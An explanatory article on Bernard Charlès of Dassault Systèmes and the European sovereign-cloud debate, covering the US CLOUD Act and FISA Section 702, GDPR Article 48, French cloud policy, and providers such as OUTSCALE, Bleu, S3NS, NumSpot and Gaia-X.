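# Bernard Charlès on European technological sovereignty and the sovereign cloud

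## Who is Bernard Charlès, and what problem is a sovereign cloud meant to solve?

Bernard Charlès is a French engineer who led Dassault Systèmes, an industrial software company based near Paris, for three decades. He publicly argued that European industry should keep its designs, data and know-how on a sovereign cloud. This is rented computing and storage whose owner, operator and data should be subject only to the law of the customer's country or the EU. Dassault Systèmes owns a sovereign cloud provider, OUTSCALE, so he had a commercial stake in this argument.

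Charlès joined Dassault Systèmes in 1983, during his military service. Charles Edelstenne had only recently founded the company, which then had about ten people, according to the ENS Paris-Saclay Alumni profile *Bernard Charlès* (2026). Charlès became head of strategy, research and development in 1988, chief executive in 1995 and executive chairman in January 2024, according to his official biography (Dassault Systèmes, 2024). On 21 February 2026 he resigned as executive chairman and director, with immediate effect and "for personal reasons" (Dassault Systèmes, 2026). Pascal Daloz, already chief executive, also became chairman. Charlès stayed on as an employee with the title "chief architect". In August, the French news site L'Informé reported that Éric Trappier, chairman of the parent Dassault group, had ended that advisory role too, and that Charlès would give up all his functions at the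 end of September and retire (Mestayer, 2026, *Bernard Charlès quitte définitivement Dassault Systèmes*).

The company's best-known product is CATIA, a program for designing objects in three dimensions. Boeing used its software in the 1990s to design the 777, which the company calls the first aircraft designed entirely digitally. Dassault Systèmes bought SolidWorks, a design program for businesses of all sizes, in 1997 and Medidata, which runs software for clinical trials, in 2019. It now also sells "virtual twins", computer models of products, factories or bodies that engineers can simulate and test. The company says it has 390,000 customers. Charlès told ENS Paris-Saclay Alumni, without citing a source, that 95% of aircraft, 80% of cars and 60% of new therapies worldwide are designed with its software.

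Even if those shares are overstated, the files are worth guarding. A drawing of a turbine blade shows its shape. A full model of the engine can also hold the materials, tolerances and simulated test results, so anyone with access can copy years of engineering work. A factory model shows how to manufacture the product at volume. Clinical data is sensitive because it contains patients' health records and can show a rival how an unreleased drug is performing.

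### Where the data sits and who can demand it

Manufacturers once kept such files on their own machines. With cloud computing, they rent machines in a provider's data centres and use their files and programs over a network, while the provider's staff keep the systems running. Unless the customer encrypts the data and keeps the keys, the provider usually has the technical means to read it. The largest providers, called hyperscalers, are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, all American.

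Nervous European customers tend to ask first where their data will be stored. A hyperscaler can easily address this by keeping the data in a European data centre. This is called data residency, and it determines which country the data is stored in, but not whose courts can give orders to the company that controls the disks.

A US narcotics investigation exposed that gap when prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for data on a server in Ireland. In July 2016 a federal appeals court held that the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law behind the warrant, did not require Microsoft to hand over data it stored abroad. The dispute had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled it in March 2018 by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. The justices then declared the case moot, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the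 CLOUD Act* recounts.

### The CLOUD Act

For cloud customers, the important part of the CLOUD Act is a sentence, added by Congress to the older law, that requires a provider to disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether that data is inside or outside the United States. Congress did not define that phrase, as the law professor Peter Swire and co-authors point out in *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019).

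The fullest official interpretation of the law is a white paper, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019). The department says it makes no difference who owns the data. It takes its idea of control from the notes to the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty. A company controls data it does not physically hold if it can "freely control production of the data" from within the country giving the order. An American parent whose administrators can log in to a data centre in Frankfurt would seem to meet that test easily. The answer is much less clear if only a European subsidiary has access, and the department says only that control over a subsidiary's data is "a fact-dependent inquiry".

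Control of data matters only once a US court has jurisdiction over the company, and European companies can fall under that jurisdiction, contrary to a common assumption. The U.S. Department of Justice writes that jurisdiction is not limited to companies with a US charter, headquarters or owner. For a foreign company, courts look at its contacts with the country, and the more deliberately it has sought American business, the more likely they are to find jurisdiction. According to a legal analysis in Global Data Review (2019), if an EU provider has a US subsidiary, US authorities can serve an order on the subsidiary directly. The order can extend to data that the European parent holds, provided the subsidiary has possession, custody or control of it. A European provider's exposure therefore depends on whether its group has a US subsidiary and what data that subsidiary can access.

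Investigators may not collect data in bulk. To obtain the contents of an account, they need a warrant from an independent judge, who must find probable cause that a specific crime has occurred and that the account holds evidence of it. The provider may tell its customer about the search unless a judge forbids it, and department policy generally limits such gag orders to one year.

Under the CLOUD Act, a provider can ask the court to modify or quash an order if the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident and disclosure would risk breaking foreign law. But this applies only to the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, and Washington and the European Commission were still negotiating one in January 2025, according to the U.S. government's *Comments on Proposed EDPB Guidelines 02/2024* (2025). Without an agreement, the provider can still invoke comity,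 an older doctrine under which a US judge weighs the interests of both countries. Prosecutors may also avoid the dispute by narrowing the request or by using a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which the other state's authorities collect the evidence themselves. Comity is a real safeguard, but it may not reassure a French manufacturer much, because a court of the requesting country does the weighing.

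The department also offers businesses two assurances. It advises its prosecutors to seek a company's data from the company itself where practical, and it denies using these orders to pass foreign trade secrets to American firms. The first assurance has an exception for cases where asking the company would compromise the investigation, which is most likely when the company is the suspect. The second is a statement of policy and of an international norm. It will satisfy customers who trust the US government, but the sovereignty argument is addressed to customers who would rather not depend on that trust.

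Encryption gives firmer protection because the Act creates no power to make a provider decrypt anything, so a provider without the keys can hand over only encrypted data. This suits an archive better than a virtual twin, since a simulation normally has to process readable data on the provider's machines.

American officials have a good reply to the charge that the law is unusual. The U.S. Department of Justice lists France among the countries that claim the power to compel production of data stored abroad, and the U.S. government points out that the EU's e-Evidence Regulation lets member states order data from a provider regardless of where the data is stored. The two sides are close on the legal principle but differ in who runs the clouds. The department says Washington receives so many foreign requests because US-based companies hold so much information. For the same reason, the American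 power matters more to Europeans than the French power does to Americans.

### Section 702 and intelligence collection

The CLOUD Act concerns criminal evidence, while Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act serves the intelligence agencies and gives Europeans much weaker safeguards. It lets the agencies acquire foreign intelligence by targeting non-US persons whom they reasonably believe to be abroad. No judge approves each target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a certification with general rules for targeting and handling data, which the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves for up to a year. The government can then direct communications providers to assist. A provider can challenge a directive before that court, which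 can hold the provider in contempt if it disobeys an order to comply. The court's orders are classified when issued.

The number of targets is large for a power that works by selecting individuals. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, cites an official estimate of 349,823 in 2025.

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but orders and directives already in force run until they expire. Sledge (2026) reported in late November, in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027 and that renewal was still in dispute. If Congress does nothing, the agencies will then generally need an individual court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would considerably reduce the problem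 for Europeans. The most debated reform, a warrant requirement, would not, because it would protect only Americans whose communications the agencies have swept up.

### What Article 48 of the GDPR forbids

By contrast, under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court's or authority's order to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article leaves the regulation's other grounds for transferring data abroad intact, so it blocks fewer transfers than it first appears to.

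The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains how this works in its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025). A foreign request alone is not a legal basis for disclosure. A company in the EU that receives one needs a lawful ground for processing the data and a separate ground for sending it out of the EU. Where a legal assistance treaty exists, the company should generally refer the foreign authority to the competent national authority. The exceptions are narrow. For law enforcement requests, the board had earlier concluded that a company's wish to avoid foreign sanctions does not outweigh the rights of the people whose data is requested.

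A provider subject to both legal systems can therefore receive a valid American order that European law forbids it to obey. The U.S. Department of Justice acknowledges that providers in this position "may be forced to choose which country's laws to follow". The two sides also disagree on how to describe the conflict. In its comments on the draft, the U.S. government asked the board to remove any suggestion that such orders may breach international law. The final text still quotes the GDPR recital to that effect.

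Article 48 has two gaps for industrial customers. First, it covers only personal data, so it applies to the patient records in a clinical trial but not to the geometry of a wing, which needs protection under other laws. Second, it applies only when the foreign authority addresses a company in the EU. Customers of an American hyperscaler with a European branch worry that a US court will order the American parent to produce data and the parent will ask its European subsidiary for it. The EDPB says that Article 48 does not apply in that case. The subsidiary must still satisfy the GDPR's general rules on transfers, and an EU decision recognising the other country's data protection as adequate may help it do so.

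### Three different risks

The law discussed so far concerns only whether someone outside Europe can read the data. In European debates, "sovereignty" usually covers two other concerns as well, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The second worry is that a foreign government could have a service cut off. It could do this through measures such as sanctions or export controls that forbid a provider to serve a customer or a country. The CLOUD Act gives no such power, since it only compels disclosure. Encryption can stop others from reading a manufacturer's files, but it can't keep the manufacturer's design software running. For that, the manufacturer needs a copy of its data that it can use elsewhere, and a supplier that can keep operating without foreign licences, updates or staff.

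The third risk, economic dependence on foreign suppliers, requires no hostile act by any government. Once a customer has built its work around one provider's tools, leaving is expensive, and the provider can raise prices or change terms. Across a whole economy, the revenue and much of the expertise accumulate abroad. Buying from a European provider addresses this dependence but does not by itself rule out foreign access to the data, because the provider may have an American subsidiary. Conversely, a European company that runs a cloud on technology licensed from Microsoft or Google can prevent American access to the data but must keep paying for the licence.

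## What has Charlès argued, and what has he said about American cloud providers?

Charlès commented on sovereign cloud in two product announcements, one from 2022 with the IT services company Atos and one from 2023 with the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation. Each comment is only a few sentences long. In the executive letter of Dassault Systèmes' *2024 Corporate Report*, he and Pascal Daloz also wrote about what industrial know-how is worth. None of these texts contains a complete argument for a European cloud, but together they supply most of one:

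1. A company's digital knowledge and know-how are its main competitive advantage (2024, with Daloz).
2. The more companies use virtual twins, the more they need platforms they can trust (2022).
3. That trust requires security at every layer, from the servers to the engineers' applications (2022).
4. Foreign jurisdiction over the provider would put the know-how at risk.
5. Europe therefore needs a sovereign cloud, which Dassault Systèmes can help to supply (2023).

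The point about foreign jurisdiction has no date because Charlès did not make it in any of the three texts. But the argument depends on it, since the other points alone support buying a very secure cloud, which an American provider could offer. Charlès did use the words "sovereign" and "sovereignty", and a reader who knows about the CLOUD Act can guess the missing reason.

In the letter, Charlès and Daloz described a coming economy in which a company's virtual assets of knowledge and know-how serve as "a powerful currency". They wanted customers to make fuller use of their 3D designs, virtual twins and product lifecycle records (which follow a product from first design to retirement) by combining them with real-world data and AI in a single environment. They presented this as a benefit, but it also makes a security breach more damaging, because a manufacturer that once kept drawings, test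 results and factory plans in separate systems could now lose all of them at once. They did not spell out that danger, but they pledged that their company would become the "most trusted partner" for protecting its customers' intellectual property.

### The Atos alliance, 2022

In 2022 Atos, a French company with a large cybersecurity business, agreed to manage and secure a separate version of 3DEXPERIENCE, the online platform where Dassault Systèmes' customers share models and run simulations. The two companies aimed the offer mainly at defence and healthcare, according to Digital Engineering 24/7's *Atos and Dassault Systèmes Join Forces to Deliver Sovereign Cloud Platform Experience*. Atos would run a security operations centre and protect the maintenance and administration work.

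Charlès said that companies and public administrations had a growing need for "hyper trusted platforms" because of the spread of virtual twins. He added that the whole stack, from IT infrastructure up to what he called "business experiences", needed consistent cybersecurity operations. This is sensible advice, since a well-guarded data centre is little help if an attacker can get in through the design software. But it covers only attacks, and a provider with excellent defences would still have to obey a valid court order.

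The offer was not specifically European either. The companies said they could set up the platform in any country, and Pierre Barnabé, then interim co-chief executive of Atos, spoke of critical industries worldwide. Digital Engineering 24/7 described the selling point as the customer's full control over its own data, processes and intellectual property, which manufacturers outside Europe could presumably have bought on the same terms.

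### The defence cloud, June 2023

At the Paris Air Show a year later, Charlès spoke directly about Europe. Dassault Aviation, which makes the Rafale fighter and belongs to the same family group as Dassault Systèmes, had chosen 3DEXPERIENCE to develop its next fighter, part of the Future Combat Air System, a joint programme of France, Germany and Spain. Dassault Systèmes (2023) announced that OUTSCALE would operate the cloud on Dassault Aviation's premises. OUTSCALE already held SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's security qualification for cloud services. Dassault Aviation's partners would work on the fighter in the same environment, and the arrangement would later extend to all the company's new programmes.

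Charlès said the partnership was making the companies "key actors in the emergence of a European sovereign cloud". He called Dassault Systèmes "the strategic, sovereign cloud partner for governments and companies" and said it could bring the same security to health care and public services. The reason he gave was that innovators with highly sensitive data must secure every phase of development, but he did not say against whom.

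In the same announcement, Éric Trappier, the chairman and chief executive of Dassault Aviation, came closer than Charlès to making a political argument. He said that France and Europe needed to build a sovereign cloud capability for joint defence programmes, and that similar initiatives already existed outside Europe. "We need to stay in the race," he said. Trappier was worried about Europe falling behind, not about foreign courts.

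Charlès said the sovereign cloud model could spread from defence to other fields, but he did not explain why customers there should accept higher prices and a narrower choice of services in exchange for protection from foreign states. Defence is the easiest case because a government has good reason to keep a fighter jet's design secret even from its allies, and will usually pay extra to do so. A hospital or a maker of kitchen appliances has less to fear from a foreign state and may lose more from having fewer services to choose from.

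Dassault Aviation also buys from a cloud that runs on American technology. Capgemini's *From policy to platform* lists it among the clients of Bleu, a company that Capgemini and Orange created to offer Microsoft's cloud services under French control. Capgemini says that none of the clients it names uses Bleu for all its work, so Dassault Aviation could still keep the fighter on OUTSCALE, its sister company's cloud.

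### From hosting to industrial AI

The French Senate's economic affairs committee scheduled a hearing with Charlès for 27 November 2024. The notice lists his name and title but no subject, so it is not evidence of any position he took.

The executive letter for 2024 is mainly about AI. In it, Charlès and Daloz promoted 3D UNIV+RSES, environments that combine virtual twins, real-world data and generative AI. Dassault Systèmes introduced these in February 2025. Charlès and Daloz called them "the most powerful environments for training our industrial AI engines" and, in the same sentence, recommended them for protecting customers' intellectual property.

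Those two aims can conflict. An AI system that had learned from many companies' aircraft designs would be more useful to the next aircraft maker, and the earlier companies would object for that reason. Charlès and Daloz did not explain in the letter whose data would train the engines, or how they would stop one customer's methods from reaching another. European ownership of the cloud does not resolve the conflict, because European companies also compete with each other. Airbus, listed in the letter as a user of the platform, competes with Dassault Aviation.

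Neither the letter nor Charlès's February 2026 resignation statement, published by Dassault Systèmes, contains anything about sovereignty. In the statement, he described himself as "a product and technology leader" and offered to help speed up adoption of 3D UNIV+RSES. He said he had driven six generations of industrial transformation over 40 years and that the seventh was now well defined.

His subject therefore moved from protected hosting for defence to AI built on industrial know-how. This is weak evidence that his thinking about sovereignty changed, because an announcement about a fighter jet would be expected to focus on defence and an annual letter on the next product line. The two subjects could easily be connected, though Charlès did not do so in either text. If an AI model absorbs a manufacturer's methods, whoever controls the model may be able to use them without seeing the original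 files.

### What he said about Amazon, Microsoft and Google

Charlès did not name Amazon, Microsoft or Google, or mention the United States or its laws, in the 2022 and 2023 announcements, the 2024 letter or his resignation statement. These texts do not justify calling him a critic of the American providers. He was promoting an alternative in which he had a commercial interest, and he left others to compare it with the American services.

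He may also have had reasons to be tactful. The 2024 letter lists Lockheed Martin, an American defence contractor, among the platform's leading users. If European manufacturers should not trust foreign suppliers with their most sensitive designs, an American manufacturer could apply the same rule to Dassault Systèmes.

### What the American companies told the National Assembly

On 13 May 2026, French executives of Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) testified under oath to a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependencies. They were answering the deputies, not Charlès, but the questions covered the issues that any case for a sovereign cloud depends on. The inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, put the three companies' combined share of the European cloud market at 70%, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026).

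On access to data, the companies mostly argued that disclosure is very rare. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, said Microsoft challenges demands for its customers' data in court and had never given a foreign authority the data of a French public-sector customer. For private companies, which include manufacturers, she said there had been one case in the past three years, but she gave no details of it. Arnaud David, who runs public affairs for AWS in France and the EU, said no request, including those that came with a secrecy order, had led AWS to give the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States.

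Google's account was less precise. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, Google Cloud's public affairs director, said US rules prevented the company from giving exact figures for requests under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Google publishes only broad ranges, such as 0 to 500, and he said its French staff knew nothing more exact. Latombe said he could not see how any company could report an exact count when some requests were secret, and the executives did not resolve this for him.

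Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, then asked whether the companies would be legally required to hand over French data if a US judge upheld the demand after every appeal. De Bilbao repeated that Microsoft contests such demands and offered a written answer. David called the situation hypothetical. Only Geraud de Lescazes answered fairly directly, saying that Google cooperates with judges wherever it operates, including American ones. Chatelain took the others' failure to say yes or no as a yes. She was right about the law, since a company under US jurisdiction can contest an order but must comply if its appeals fail.

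The companies' better argument, which De Bilbao and David both made, is that a provider cannot hand over data it cannot read. David said that Nitro, the system AWS builds its servers around, stops AWS staff from reaching customers' data. Microsoft offers confidential computing, in which the processor shields data from the cloud's operator even while a program is using it, and the customer can keep the encryption keys. If these systems work as described, they close much of the gap that ordinary encryption leaves for virtual twins, but the customer would still have to trust hardware and software that the American provider designs and updates.

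### Could Washington switch the service off?

Aurélien Taché, a left-wing deputy, asked what the companies would do if the US government ordered them to stop serving France. De Bilbao thought the chance of this was extremely low or even nil. She said Microsoft had promised to expand its European data centres by 40% by 2027, and that cutting off its customers would be suicidal. This is a good reason to believe Microsoft would resist such an order, but a weaker reason to believe it could refuse one.

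The companies also described products that they said could keep running in a crisis:

- AWS opened a separate European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with its staff, management and infrastructure in Europe and its own copy of the source code. AWS promises customers twelve months' notice before it ends any of the services.
- Google sells a version of its cloud that has no connection to Google at all. For its ordinary cloud, it has promised customers access to the code if service stops. Geraud de Lescazes admitted that this would not be simple and that customers would need engineers able to use it.
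- Microsoft sells Azure Local, which customers can run fully disconnected on hardware they own.

Like the defence cloud of 2023, the disconnected products can run on machines at the customer's own site. The main difference is the nationality of the company that writes the software and supplies the updates.

Latombe tested these assurances by raising the case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court whom the United States has sanctioned. He asked Google whether Guillou could open a Gmail account, even as a private individual. Geraud de Lescazes confirmed that Guillou could not. De Bilbao said Microsoft had not cut off the court's services and offered to send a note with more information. David said he could not answer for AWS, because its customers are mainly businesses.

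Guillou's case is the hearing's most concrete evidence for the sovereignty argument. US sanctions already determine whom an American provider will serve in France. An order against a large European manufacturer would do far more economic damage, including to American companies, and is much less likely. But a manufacturer planning a product that will stay in service for 40 years could reasonably want protection against such an order.

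### Dependence and the cost of going without

At the hearing, AWS and Google also said they no longer charge customers to move their data to another provider. Geraud de Lescazes said unfair software licences kept customers captive. Google had filed a complaint against Microsoft in Brussels over this issue and later withdrew it. Chatelain said the IT director of a large organisation had told the inquiry that a new Microsoft contract cost 20% more than the old one for the same services. De Bilbao attributed price rises to better products, higher costs and exchange rates, and said exchange rates had also led to a price cut of about 7.6% in February 2026.

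The executives' reply on European ownership was that nobody owns the whole supply chain. De Bilbao told the Assemblée nationale that no state or company could master all of AI alone, and Julien Lépine of AWS made a similar point about chips, servers and routers. This is true, but Charlès had not claimed otherwise. In 2022 he asked for consistent security across the whole stack, from the infrastructure to the applications, and a company can provide that on imported chips.

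Geraud de Lescazes's argument is harder for Charlès's side to answer. He said the risk lies in going without the world's best technologies, not in using them. Sébastien Missoffe, the head of Google France, told the deputies that Google was already working with large French industrial groups on digital twins, which Dassault Systèmes calls virtual twins. These groups have much of the same know-how to protect, and they have judged working with an American provider to be worth the risk.

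## How did his position fit with the French "cloud de confiance" and Gaia-X?

French policy helped Charlès's company, Dassault Systèmes, and then its competitors. From 2021 the government required ministries to keep sensitive data on clouds protected from foreign law, and the company's subsidiary OUTSCALE already sold one. But the government also let French companies meet that requirement with technology licensed from Microsoft and Google. By then the government had been trying to create an alternative to American clouds for ten years, and Dassault Systèmes had taken part in two earlier attempts.

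### Andromède and the 2019 request

Andromède was a 2011 plan for a French cloud company owned by Orange, Thales, Dassault Systèmes and the state. The aim was to keep French data away from American providers and the Patriot Act, a US surveillance law. In *Question écrite n° 119124*, the deputy Jean-Christophe Lagarde put the state's contribution at €135 million and the private partners' at €150 million. He objected that good French clouds already existed and that the state would be subsidising a large competitor to them. The government replied that smaller companies could apply to the same fund. It would not say that ministries would buy from the new company, because procurement law required competitive bidding.

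The partners then failed to agree, and two rival companies split the money, according to Les Echos' *A page is turning for the French sovereign cloud*. Orange and Thales founded Cloudwatt, while the telecoms operator SFR and the computer maker Bull founded Numergy. Dassault Systèmes joined neither. Les Echos does not explain why the partners disagreed.

Two years after the launch, Cloudwatt claimed revenue of only $2 million and Numergy had billed 6 million. The state stopped paying after providing about half the sum it had promised. Orange bought out Cloudwatt's other shareholders and scheduled the company's closure for February 2020. The state had given both companies capital but no guaranteed customers, and splitting a small market between them probably made it harder for either to succeed.

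In October 2019 the finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, tried again. He said he had asked Dassault Systèmes and OVH, a French cloud provider, to work on a "trustworthy cloud" for companies' most sensitive data, as Thomas (2019) reported in *France recruits Dassault Systemes, OVH for alternative to U.S. cloud firms*. He expected the first results that December. The project would start with France and Germany and might later extend to the rest of Europe. Le Maire called the reach of the CLOUD Act "totally unacceptable".

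The two companies did not go on to build a joint cloud, and they still compete. But the Franco-German idea survived in Gaia-X, which the two governments began at about the same time. It is unclear how much the companies' work contributed to it.

### The 2021 policy

Le Maire announced a national cloud strategy on 17 May 2021. Unlike Andromède, it created demand as well as supply. The French government's *Stratégie nationale pour le cloud* (2021) describes three parts:

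- **A label.** "Cloud de confiance", or trusted cloud, is for services where only European law applies to the customer's data. A provider needs SecNumCloud to use it, and ANSSI was revising SecNumCloud to add protection against non-European law.
- **A rule for state data.** Ministries and the bodies under them must keep sensitive data on the state's internal clouds or on a commercial cloud with SecNumCloud. The government only encouraged local authorities and operators of vital services to do the same.
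- **Money.** The government planned to spend €667 million on research, training and shared data projects. With private and European funds, the total came to about €1.8 billion over four years.

This suited OUTSCALE. It had held SecNumCloud since 2019, and in November 2021 only two other providers had it.

However, a 2023 circular let existing projects stay where they were until twelve months after an "acceptable" alternative became available in France. The free-software entrepreneur Jean-Paul Smets pointed out in *Confiance numérique ou autonomie, il faut choisir* (2023) that this exemption from the rule had no end date if officials judged no alternative acceptable. His example was the Health Data Hub, a national platform for health data that ran on Microsoft's cloud.

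Cyrielle Chatelain presented the National Assembly inquiry's findings in July 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 47*, 2026). She said SecNumCloud effectively contained the risks in central government. But the justice, culture and social affairs ministries were still using non-compliant clouds, and operators of vital services relied heavily on non-European ones. The 2024 SREN law requires sensitive state data to be protected, but the inquiry still had to ask the government to publish the decrees that put the law into effect.

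The three hyperscalers' combined share of the European market has barely changed. The government put it at 69% in 2021, and the inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, cited 70% in 2026. The policy has protected some government data, but it has not made Europe less dependent on them. In May 2026 the Direction générale des Entreprises (2026), the economy ministry's business department, opened a consultation on revising the strategy, including whether to give preference to European suppliers.

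### Should French companies license American technology?

Le Maire had said in 2021 that the best cloud companies in the world were American. He suggested that Microsoft or Google could license their technology to French companies, which would run it under French control. Two licensed clouds came out of this:

- Bleu belongs half to Capgemini and half to Orange. It offers Microsoft's Azure cloud and Microsoft 365 office software to the French public sector and to critical industries such as finance, transport and health, according to Capgemini (2026).
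- S3NS is a Thales company that runs Google's cloud technology. Thales presented it in June 2022.

Microsoft told an Assemblée nationale hearing in 2021 that Bleu would have only French shareholders and would serve customers only in France. Microsoft would supply Bleu under a commercial licence, and it argued that this put Bleu outside the reach of American law.

The main argument for licensing is practical. Capgemini points out that a ministry that already uses Microsoft's software can move its sensitive data to Bleu without retraining its IT staff or disrupting its work. The government was also in a hurry, and although it accepted that foreign law posed a serious risk, it did not want this to delay cloud adoption indefinitely. I think this argument is reasonable, since a purely European cloud can't protect its intended customers' data if they stay with Amazon.

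The first objection from Charlès's own group was about timing. David Chassan of OUTSCALE said the announcement of Bleu was a way of occupying the ground and asking customers to wait until 2024 without changing anything (Piquard, 2022, in Le Monde). Chassan had a commercial interest in this criticism, but the wait was longer than he expected. S3NS obtained SecNumCloud qualification on 17 December 2025, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*. Bleu became generally available only in October 2026, with several dozen services and a target of about a hundred by the end of the year, according to Clapaud's *Le cloud Bleu est là* (2026).

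Bleu's SecNumCloud status is less certain. ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* gave the first half of 2026 as the expected date. Capgemini, a co-owner, describes Bleu's environment as "ANSSI-certified", but a dated decision from ANSSI would be better evidence.

In a written question of July 2022, *Offre Google Cloud-Thales*, Latombe complained that Thales and Google were using the promise of a trusted cloud to sign customers up for ordinary Google hosting in the meantime. He also doubted that Thales could check Google's code properly. He had heard that updates would reach S3NS three days after Google released them, and one update could contain months of work by hundreds of engineers. The government answered almost a year later that S3NS would have to meet every SecNumCloud requirement, including limits on foreign shareholdings.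 Thales now says that S3NS has access to the source code and audits it in detail.

Smets made the broader economic argument that the policy steers public money towards American technology even when a French company runs the cloud. He said SecNumCloud obliges a provider to check free software line by line, whereas a contract with the supplier can be enough for proprietary software. In his view, a large American publisher can take on the legal risk of such a contract, but a small European one can't. Smets sells free software, so he has an interest too. His criticism also applied to Charlès's side, as he found that all four infrastructure services with SecNumCloud in July 2023, including OUTSCALE's, relied on products from the American companies VMware or Cisco.

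By 2026 OUTSCALE had moved to a more moderate position. In April its chief executive, Philippe Miltin, testified under oath that the approval of the first "hybrid" cloud, a French-run service on American technology, had shifted the debate to technological dependence and the risk of a cut-off (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2026). He worried more about price rises than about a cut-off, but he did not want customers to abandon the hyperscalers. He recommended sovereign clouds for sensitive data and critical work, and had no objection to American ones for the rest.

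Orange seems to sort its own data in a similar way. Its business division began moving 70% of its IT infrastructure to Bleu but planned to keep the most sensitive applications on Cloud Avenue, its own private cloud, according to Converge Digest. Bleu was still going through the SecNumCloud process at the time, which may partly explain the caution.

Charlès backed a competitor to Bleu and S3NS, but he does not appear to have commented publicly on either company or on licensing. Chassan's and Miltin's statements give OUTSCALE's position, which may or may not have been his.

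### NumSpot

On 26 October 2022, Dassault Systèmes announced NumSpot with Bouygues Telecom, the French post office's digital subsidiary Docaposte, and Banque des Territoires, part of the state-owned Caisse des Dépôts. They aimed it at hospitals, banks, insurers and public bodies, many of which Bleu also wanted as customers.

Many French clouds rented out basic computing power and storage but offered few of the ready-made tools, such as managed databases, that developers get from Amazon or Microsoft. To address this weakness, NumSpot would add those tools, along with Docaposte's software, to OUTSCALE's infrastructure. The partners promised to launch the service in France in 2023 and expand into Europe afterwards, according to Dassault Systèmes (2022).

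Charlès's statement for the launch was more political than his comments on the Atos alliance or the defence cloud. He placed NumSpot "in a new geopolitical context" and said it would bring together "a sovereign ecosystem" that could become a digital pillar for citizens in Europe. He did not explain the new context, but Russia had invaded Ukraine eight months earlier, and he may have had that in mind more than American courts. Most of the statement was about combining public and industrial organisations and about the proven technology of OUTSCALE and 3DEXPERIENCE.

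NumSpot was also late. Its managed tools became available in April 2025, according to Numspot, about two years later than first promised. Its infrastructure service obtained SecNumCloud qualification only on 1 September 2026 (Numspot, 2026), and the tools, which the company was created to provide, are still being qualified. S3NS, the Google-based cloud, was qualified more than eight months earlier. Customers of the French alternative therefore also faced the wait that Chassan had complained about, although they could buy OUTSCALE's own qualified infrastructure throughout.

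NumSpot still has its four original shareholders, but its plans have changed. It now presents itself as a platform that can run on several providers' infrastructure. Éric Haddad, its executive chairman, told the deputies in April 2026 that the founders soon realised one more French cloud might only divide a small market further. The company builds its tools from open-source software, and Haddad hopes to expand into neighbouring countries by using local data centres. In September 2026 it extended a partnership with the French AI company Mistral AI to offer AI tools to public and regulated organisations, according to LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine : Numspot étend son partenariat avec Mistral AI* (2026).

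Haddad's worry about a divided market is fair, and it recalls Cloudwatt and Numergy. The French advisory council CIANum similarly concluded in *Souveraineté numérique* that private sovereign projects are sometimes promising but struggle to reach critical mass and lack coordination.

### Gaia-X

Gaia-X is an association that writes common rules so that customers can compare and combine services from different providers, though it is often mistaken for a European cloud. A provider describes its service in a standard, machine-readable form, and approved clearing houses check the description against the rules. Services can then earn labels, the strictest of which requires a European provider and protection from non-European law. Companies can also use the rules to set up "data spaces", where, for example, carmakers and their suppliers share data while each keeps control of its own.

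OUTSCALE was a founding member of Gaia-X. In November 2020 it formed an alliance with three other European companies to develop services for satellite data under Gaia-X's principles. Dassault Systèmes (2020) announced the alliance and described Gaia-X as the launch pad for an "Airbus of Artificial Intelligence". Servane Augier, then OUTSCALE's chief operating officer, called Gaia-X a "sovereign and reliable digital infrastructure". Charlès is not known to have commented on Gaia-X. In 2021 OUTSCALE belonged to a French consortium that was to receive €15 million in public money to design the core services linking the different providers.

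The main dispute was over membership. Gaia-X admitted American and Chinese companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Huawei and Alibaba, but reserved seats on its board for European ones. Admitting them made sense because rules for moving data between clouds are of limited use if the largest providers ignore them. Critics feared that these companies would weaken the rules from inside. Scaleway, a French provider and founding member, left in November 2021, the same month the government named it as part of the consortium.

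The two sides wanted different things from Gaia-X. The French government described it as an open marketplace where suppliers would compete fairly and sovereign services for sensitive data would be one category. American membership makes sense in such a marketplace, but much less sense in a project to replace American providers, which is what the talk of a new Airbus suggested.

By 2026 Gaia-X had produced rules, labels, open-source software and a number of data-space projects, which is a respectable output for a standards body. But a manufacturer still could not rent a Gaia-X cloud in place of Amazon's. Standards do little for Charlès's aim of keeping industrial know-how on European infrastructure unless customers insist on the strictest label.

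### The fight over an EU definition

In 2021 the French government also sought to make SecNumCloud the model for the highest level of the EU's planned cloud security certificate, the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS). This would have opened a much larger market to OUTSCALE, and NumSpot's founders were already designing their service to meet the future scheme.

Other governments, including the Dutch, objected that sovereignty criteria would shut out American providers and reduce customers' choice. A March 2024 draft dropped the criteria. French providers then hoped for a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, the law behind the scheme, but the version presented in early 2026 also left out protection against extraterritorial laws, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Le règlement européen sur le cloud et l'IA s'inspire du SecNumCloud*.

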